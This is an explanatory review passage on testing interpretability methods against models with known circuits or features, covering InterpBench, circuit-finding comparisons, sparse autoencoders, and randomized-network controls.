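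Zero ablation gave a different result. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting one component outside the circuit to zero changed the output every time. This is unsurprising because the strictness loss allows constant contributions. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

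Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once gave a more troubling result. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On `frac_prevs`, it was zero when errors had to be below 0.05, and only 84% even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues explain that replacing many activations together can put a network into a state that no input produces. Training also swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time, so it did little to make these models robust to losing all of them. Whatever the cause, the known circuit for `frac_prevs` is not faithful by this measure, so a method that searches for the most faithful circuit could justifiably return a different one.

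### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the `frac_prevs` models, they measured the difference between two histograms of feed-forward layer weights with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with averages, and recorded the accuracy at each threshold. They then correlated these accuracies with those of the ordinary transformers, averaging over five programs.

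| Model | Difference in weights from ordinary training | Correlation of accuracies with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Interchange training without strictness | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of trained model are much more like ordinary transformers than Tracr's models are. The strictness loss may make models slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support that conclusion.

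The weight histogram is weak evidence about how a network works, because shuffling the weights in a matrix would not change the histogram. The second comparison is more relevant, since it tests how the networks respond to a circuit-finding method.

### Several circuits in one layer

Each InterpBench model does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. The InterpBench models therefore have few features to store and little need for superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them.

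In follow-up work, researchers trained transformers on several tasks at once, so that more than one known circuit ran through the same feed-forward layer. Each circuit had its own attention heads. The researchers designed four tasks by hand, including checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated tokens. A label at the start of each input identified the task.

Swaps between tasks could give an input made of letters the label for the bracket task, whose program has no rule for letters. The researchers replaced these letters with random brackets before running the program.

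They hoped that single neurons would take part in several tasks, but did not get as far as checking this or training sparse autoencoders on the models. They also saw a problem with the planned test, because the training specifies which layer does each job but not how the layer represents it. If a sparse autoencoder did not find the expected features, nobody could tell whether it had missed them or the network had stored different ones.

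### Five ways to find a circuit

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on their 16 main program-based models:

- **ACDC** ablates one connection at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.
- **Node subnetwork probing** uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.
- **Edge subnetwork probing** does the same for connections.
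- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of swapping each connection from a gradient, without making the swap.
- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs.

They scored each method by its AUROC for separating the circuit's connections from the rest. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

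| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing. An earlier test on two compiled programs could not distinguish the two methods because both identified the right components perfectly.

ACDC's advantage over edge subnetwork probing is much less certain. The paper names a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.54. The published p-values fit a test that compares the methods model by model. If that test was used, ACDC was slightly but fairly consistently better. However, the paper made ten such comparisons, and a p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after the usual correction for that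 many.

Gupta and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC, and concluded from this that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. With only 16 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

EAP did worst. The researchers found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until no errors remained. This is less of a problem for EAP-IG, because integrated gradients can give credit even where the gradient at the input is close to zero.

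### Do the rankings hold up?

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, while ACDC came first when they used every available threshold. EAP did much better than in the original comparison, with a median slightly below 0.946. They used other known models to decide whether to rank each method's connections by raw score or absolute value, which may have helped EAP.

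They also trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to recognise circuit connections in 25 of the known models, and tested it on the other 16. Its median AUROC was 0.946. But when it was limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, a median of only 53% of the connections it chose were correct, and it found 46% of the circuit.

An AUROC can be this high because most connections are easy to reject. Suppose a network has 262 connections, of which 15 belong to the circuit. A method that ranks 13 wrong connections first, then all 15 right ones, has an AUROC of 0.947, even though only two of its top 15 connections belong to the circuit.

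*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without intervening on the model. It uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that removes weak links. Its accuracy was identical to EAP-IG's on 11 of 16 InterpBench programs. CircuitLasso, EAP-IG and EAP all erred mainly by missing true connections.

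CircuitLasso's success may depend partly on how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues expect the strictness loss to make components outside the circuit roughly constant on the task's inputs, and a constant component can't correlate with anything. In a language model, many components vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the task being studied.

### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

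Researchers usually have no known circuit to compare with, so they choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. The tests covered ten InterpBench models and four tasks on ordinary trained transformers, with three of those tasks on GPT-2 small.

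Their faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 inputs. They judged which of two circuits was really better by replacing all activations outside each circuit with activations from other inputs, then measuring how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 new inputs. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matches the full model's answer less often on the new inputs.

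Each candidate was a copy of the known circuit with between one connection and 75% of its connections replaced by others from outside the circuit. When the faithfulness score also used activations from other inputs (resampling), it misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of candidate pairs, depending on the InterpBench model. The median loss from a misranking was 0.52 percentage points, or about 14 of the 2,700 answers checked per circuit, but in nearly a quarter of the misranked pairs the loss was at least five points.

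Zero ablation did far worse, misranking between 8% and 70% of candidate pairs, with a median loss of 13.7 points. In one model, which swaps neighbouring elements of a list, the known circuit lost to an altered version in 72% of comparisons. The altered versions that won agreed with the full model 61 points less often on average.

This is probably partly because training allowed components outside the known circuit to supply constants. Zero ablation removes these constants, so an altered circuit that happens to keep an important one can score higher than the known circuit.

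Geng and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits produced by circuit-finding methods, half of them on InterpBench. They restored the original activations of some excluded connections in both circuits and checked whether the faithfulness score then ranked the better circuit higher. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking on both the original and the new inputs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

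This is good evidence that the replaced activations contributed to those errors. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets per pair and looked only for reversals in the right direction. The experiment doesn't show how often restoring activations would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

The study also provides less evidence about known circuits than its use of InterpBench might suggest, because it scores circuits by their behaviour on new inputs rather than their overlap with the known circuit. An incorrect circuit can therefore score higher than the known one. On all ten InterpBench models, the circuits EAP-IG found had average agreement with the full model at least as high as the known circuit's. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs without being the mechanism that produces them.

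Even the size of a known circuit depends on how one describes it. InterpBench's test keeps whole components, while Geng and colleagues needed a list of connections. For one model, the published circuit has 30 connections, but reproducing what its components do required 587, because each component sends its output to many others.

### Language models as explainers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) adapts InterpBench to test how well a method explains what a circuit's parts do, after the circuit has been found. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with a total of 163 components (120 feed-forward layers and 43 attention heads). The researchers traced each component back to its line in the RASP program, wrote a short description of it, and gave it one of five role tags. In `frac_prevs`,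 for example, the feed-forward layer that marks each "x" is an indicator, and the head that averages the marks is an aggregator.

An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal with interventions. It can try up to three proposals per component. They ran it with four language models, all since superseded. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written answers, and each answer received the lower of the two grades.

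| Model | Correct role tags | Quality of descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive given that always choosing the most common tag, "mapper", would score 0.44, since it applies to 72 of the 163 components. Writing descriptions is a harder test, and even the best model averaged only slightly above "partially correct".

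In a smaller sample, the three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations. More of the failures came from incomplete tests and faulty code. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

A correct description of the task doesn't show that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent may have inferred the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it made an intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. Removing HyVE's testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions only modestly, from 0.75 to 0.65 with Claude and from 0.63 to 0.60 with GPT-5.4. The component descriptions are therefore better evidence that an agent understood the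 network than the task descriptions are.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude, HyVE described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, and with GPT-5.4, six correctly and three partly correctly. With Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, it got one right and seven wrong, often because the descriptions presented signals that merely accompanied the answer as causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, and the descriptions used as the correct answers came from the researchers' interventions, not from a program.

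## How far results on small known models carry over to large ones

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE described small known circuits well and a circuit in Llama-3-8B badly. People who test a method on small known models usually want to know whether it is sound, meaning it would correctly explain the large model they care about. How much they can learn from a test depends on how often sound methods pass it and how often unsound ones do.

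### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose that 90% of sound methods pass a test on a small known model, and that 60% of unsound ones pass too because the test is easy. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the method is sound by the ratio of the two chances of getting that result:

- A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.
- A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, so it divides them by 4.

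If a method starts with a 50% probability of being sound, a pass raises that to 60% and a failure lowers it to 20%. It takes four independent passes to make up for one failure. Passes on several InterpBench models with the same circuit are not fully independent, so together they are closer to one pass than to several.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a method is sound if unsound methods rarely pass. If 90% of sound methods passed but only 20% of unsound ones did, a pass would multiply the odds that a method is sound by 4.5. Tests aimed at a particular mistake, such as overlooking a backup mechanism, are therefore more informative than tests that nearly every method passes.

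The calculation applies to claims about a particular large model. A claim about every model of some kind can be refuted without probabilities, because one failure is enough.

### When a failure does not carry over

A failure is strong evidence against a method only if sound methods rarely fail. They may fail often if the small model violates an assumption that holds in large models. If 65% of sound methods and 60% of unsound ones passed in the example, a failure would multiply the odds that a method is sound by 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88, which would barely change them.

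Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores low on the InterpBench models, but this result may not carry over to large language models. The low scores may be due to the very small gradients that remain when training removes every error. Language models always make some errors in predicting text, so their gradients may not shrink in the same way.

A method's success can also depend on something peculiar to the small model. ACDC found the circuits of two compiled programs perfectly with zero ablation, but zero ablation was the worse choice on GPT-2 small. Successes and failures are both more likely to carry over when there is evidence that the small model resembles large ones, such as InterpBench's more natural weights or the patterns that SynthSAEBench shares with language models. Running the same methods on both small and large models and comparing the results is a more direct check.

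### The same methods on a known model and on language models

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the same circuit-finding methods on a small model with a known circuit and on four language models. Following InterpBench's procedure, they trained the small model, a transformer with six layers and four attention heads per layer, to use that circuit to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The language models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

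On the known model, each method's score was its AUROC for picking out the circuit's connections. The correct circuits in the language models are unknown, so faithfulness was measured there instead, for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7 because they recover almost none of the model's performance until they contain more than half the network.

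The table includes two versions of EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). One averages gradients between the embeddings of two inputs, and the other between two sets of activations, layer by layer. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output is similar to the next one's input, and it makes no interventions. Exact patching swaps each connection separately and measures the effect.

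| Method | Known model (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP with interchange interventions | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
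| Attribution to neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Attribution to neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues' scores can be used to calculate how well the rankings agree, though they don't report this themselves. For the seven methods they ran on every model, the rank correlation between the known model and a language model is 0.47 for GPT-2 small and between 0.62 and 0.67 for the other three. Between any two of the language models, it is at least 0.93. Testing the methods on GPT-2 small would have been a better guide to which one works best on Llama-3.1 than testing them on the known model.

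Some of this gap arises because the two kinds of score measure different things. The language models' score is computed by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a second input. As Mueller and colleagues point out, this favours methods that use the same kind of replacement when searching for circuits. That may be why EAP with averages ranked second on the known model and lower elsewhere. The faithfulness score also gives most of its weight to large circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 10% of the connections and everything from 20% upward would still score 0.15.

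Information flow routes passed on the known model, where they tied with one version of EAP-IG, but on the three newer language models they did about as badly as random scores or worse. This may be because the known model does only one task, so most of what its components write is relevant to that task. In a language model, one component may pass another a lot of information unrelated to names.

Exact patching scored below random on the known model and did poorly on Qwen-2.5, but came first on GPT-2 small. The method is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, which Mueller and colleagues suggest hurt its performance. It also measures each connection separately, which may be a poor guide to what happens when many are replaced together.

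The known model is a single network with a single circuit, so chance may have affected how the methods ranked on it. For example, random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the reported figure is 0.44. The best method on the known model, a version of EAP-IG, was also among the best on the language models for the same task. It was not among the best on school science questions. On the easier set, it scored 0.30 on Llama-3.1, compared with 0.11 for the other version of EAP-IG (lower is better).

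### Sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model

*MIB* also tests methods for finding a particular variable inside a language model. The researchers first write down an algorithm that the model might use. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. The method being tested selects features that might store the position, and an interchange intervention checks whether swapping those features changes the model's answer as the algorithm predicts.

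On the easier science questions, the predictions for the position variable in Gemma-2 were right this often, averaged over layers:

- 76% for directions trained on the algorithm's own predictions
- 63% for a selection of the activations' ordinary dimensions
- 54% for a selection of sparse autoencoder latents
- 43% for the whole activation.

The other tasks gave broadly similar results, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary dimensions. Supervised classifiers had also beaten sparse autoencoder latents on synthetic activations and in the chess-playing transformer, so in this case the weakness found on known features carried over to larger models.

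A low score is harder to interpret when the model's algorithm is a guess. When Gemma-2 added two-digit numbers, every method did about as well as chance at finding a variable for carrying the one. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma-2 may not use one. If a compiler had written the variable into the network, a low score would mean that the methods had missed it.

High scores can be ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions to find a variable did substantially better on these tasks. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a sufficiently flexible mapping can score highly even if the network doesn't implement the proposed algorithm. Running the same methods on a network known not to use the algorithm would show how much of the improvement comes from flexibility.

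### A language model built to have readable units

Synthetic activations come with a list of features but no network that computes with them, and compiled transformers don't process ordinary text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried to fill this gap with 35 small language models trained on children's stories. Each has five layers and 256-dimensional activations. In 28 of them, each feed-forward layer keeps the values of only its most active neurons (8 to 64 of them, depending on the model) and sets the rest to zero. The other seven have no such limit and serve as comparisons.

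In the main model, each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, of which 8 stay active for each token. Korznikov and colleagues say the model provides an "operational ground truth" in two senses. Structurally, the layer's output is always a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron, and the weights specify those vectors exactly. Semantically, each neuron should stand for something a person can understand, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

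The structural claim holds by design, but the researchers had to test the semantic one by experiment. They had a language model describe 100 neurons and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 67% for neurons from one with equally wide layers. This is good evidence that limiting the active neurons makes them easier to describe. But sparse autoencoders with partly frozen directions had also done well on a similar test, so a high score doesn't prove that a description captures what a neuron does.

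Researchers can know every unit in a network and still not know which combination of units is the circuit. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right next word at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. The median size of these circuits was 12 neurons. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reach 96%, but setting those three to zero in the full model still left 91% of the original probability, so other neurons must have been able to produce the word without them.

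### How sparse autoencoders scored on it

Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the third layer's output, with 8,192 latents and at most 8 active at a time. These settings matched the layer exactly. They compared it with a transcoder, a similar design that predicts the layer's output from its input. They then found the learned direction closest to each neuron's true output vector and averaged the cosine similarities.

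The sparse autoencoder scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. The same number of random directions would score about 0.24 if the true vectors were spread evenly. The sparse autoencoder had therefore learned something about the vectors but recovered few of them accurately. The transcoder still scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active latents or switched to the BatchTopK or Matryoshka design.

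On an ordinary language model, such a poor score might arise because activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions. The activations here have that structure by design, so this can't explain the score.

There is still reason to expect the transcoder to do better, even though Korznikov and colleagues call its task harder because it isn't given the output it has to reproduce. The true layer selects its active neurons by applying one set of weights to the input, and the transcoder can learn those weights. A sparse autoencoder has to infer from the output alone which 8 of the 8,192 neurons produced it, and its single encoding layer may not be able to do that reliably even if it has the right directions. This would explain the failure, but sparse autoencoders on larger models generally use the same kind of encoder, so they may have the same problem.

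In the earlier tests on synthetic data, a TopK sparse autoencoder recovered almost all the features when there were 32 per dimension, all independent and equally frequent. The Sparse Transformer also has 32 neurons per dimension, but its neurons respond to real text, so some are active much more often than others and many are active together. TopK scored only 0.46 here, though it still did better than BatchTopK at 0.41 and Matryoshka at 0.37. This ranking differs from the results on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka learned the best directions.

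Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model trained on children's stories lacks features for abstract reasoning or broad knowledge of the world. They think larger versions may be possible, because widening a layer can make up for having fewer active neurons. They estimate that a layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to predict text as well with 8 active neurons as with 64. They also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed contributions from about 150 neurons in the sparse one, so the layer could be used to test methods on superposition while the original features are still approximately known.

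### Simplified models can mislead

Another approach is to simplify a large model until it is easy to study, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. The simplified model can match the original on inputs like those in the training data but differ from it on others. A model might compute x1 + x2, where x1 ranges from −10 to 10 in the training data and x2 only from −0.1 to 0.1. Dropping x2 changes the output by at most 0.1 on the training data, but by 5 on a new input with x2 = 5.

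*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports this problem in two-layer transformers trained on brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The brackets must close in the right order, so ([]) is allowed and ([)] is not. The simplified versions agreed fairly well with the originals on sequences with structures from the training data. On new structures, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often behaved differently. Someone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the originals had learned the rule.

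These networks were small, but the same thing could happen in a large one if a direction that hardly matters on familiar inputs becomes important on new ones. A simplified model therefore needs testing on inputs unlike those used to make it. So does a semi-synthetic transformer, because its training enforces the known circuit only on inputs like the training ones.

A second study of bracket languages, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), examines methods that inspect one component at a time. Programmers usually check brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a pile and removing the top one when its partner arrives. A transformer that worked similarly might focus its attention on the last bracket still open, but trained two-layer transformers often had attention patterns that looked nothing like this.

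A completed pair of brackets has no effect on which bracket may close next, so a network should make the same prediction after `(` as after `([]`. For transformers with a very simple first layer, the paper proves that a balance condition on the second layer's attention is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions on sequences of any length. Many different attention patterns satisfy this condition, and only some of them resemble a stack.

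A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another can compute 6x with weights of 2 and 3 or with weights of −1 and −6, so inspecting the first weight alone doesn't show what the network computes. The proof covers only a particular kind of small transformer, but the problem with inspecting single parts probably extends to large ones, which have more parts that can compensate for one another. It doesn't affect methods that test the network as a whole. The balance condition, for example, is a useful fact about the whole network, since training transformers to satisfy it more closely made them better at handling longer sequences.

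### Checking against a partly known circuit

No large model's workings are fully known, but researchers have worked out parts of a few. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses one of these partial explanations. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. Features in this kind of transcoder can contribute to the outputs of their own feed-forward layer and all later ones. The researchers then traced which features influenced the completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

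When a sentence gives a starting year and stops before the end year, GPT-2 small tends to complete it with a later year. An earlier study had found neurons that together raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. The transcoder also had influential features that favoured larger numbers, and finding them did not require the earlier study's laborious experiments.

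The details often did not match. The most influential feature for the answer 18 strongly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature was active only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, which seems wrong for the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it responded to contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

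Goodfire suggests several reasons for the differences. The researchers chose the features from one prompt, while the earlier study had combined many. Their measure of a feature's effect also treats each feature in isolation and was designed for neurons. But the earlier account may also have been incomplete, because it too came from interpretability methods.

A failure is less informative when the answer key may be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the key is right 70% of the time, and that when it is wrong, sound and unsound methods alike fail 80% of the time. When the key is right, the earlier chances of failure apply. A sound method then fails 31% of the time and an unsound one 52%, so a failure multiplies the odds that a method is sound by about 0.6, compared with 0.25 when the key is reliable.

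### Comparing a trained network with random ones

A check that needs no answer key at all is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights, as in the randomization of Inception v3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

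If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive. They were much more accurate than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks.

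Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A probe's accuracy reflects both this information and whatever the network has computed, and comparison with random networks helps separate the two.

The choice of weights to randomize depends on the question. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept its trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and randomized only the later layers. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did significantly better. Randomizing the embeddings as well would instead have tested whether training had taught the network anything about geography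 at all.

BERT and Pythia-160m are small by current standards, but the test can also be used on large models. It doesn't require retraining the model, and researchers can use controls that need less compute, such as randomizing a single block of layers or shuffling the labels. For circuits and sparse autoencoders too, a significant result would rule out only that a random network would have scored as well. The explanation could still be wrong in ways that researchers could detect only if they already knew how the model worked.
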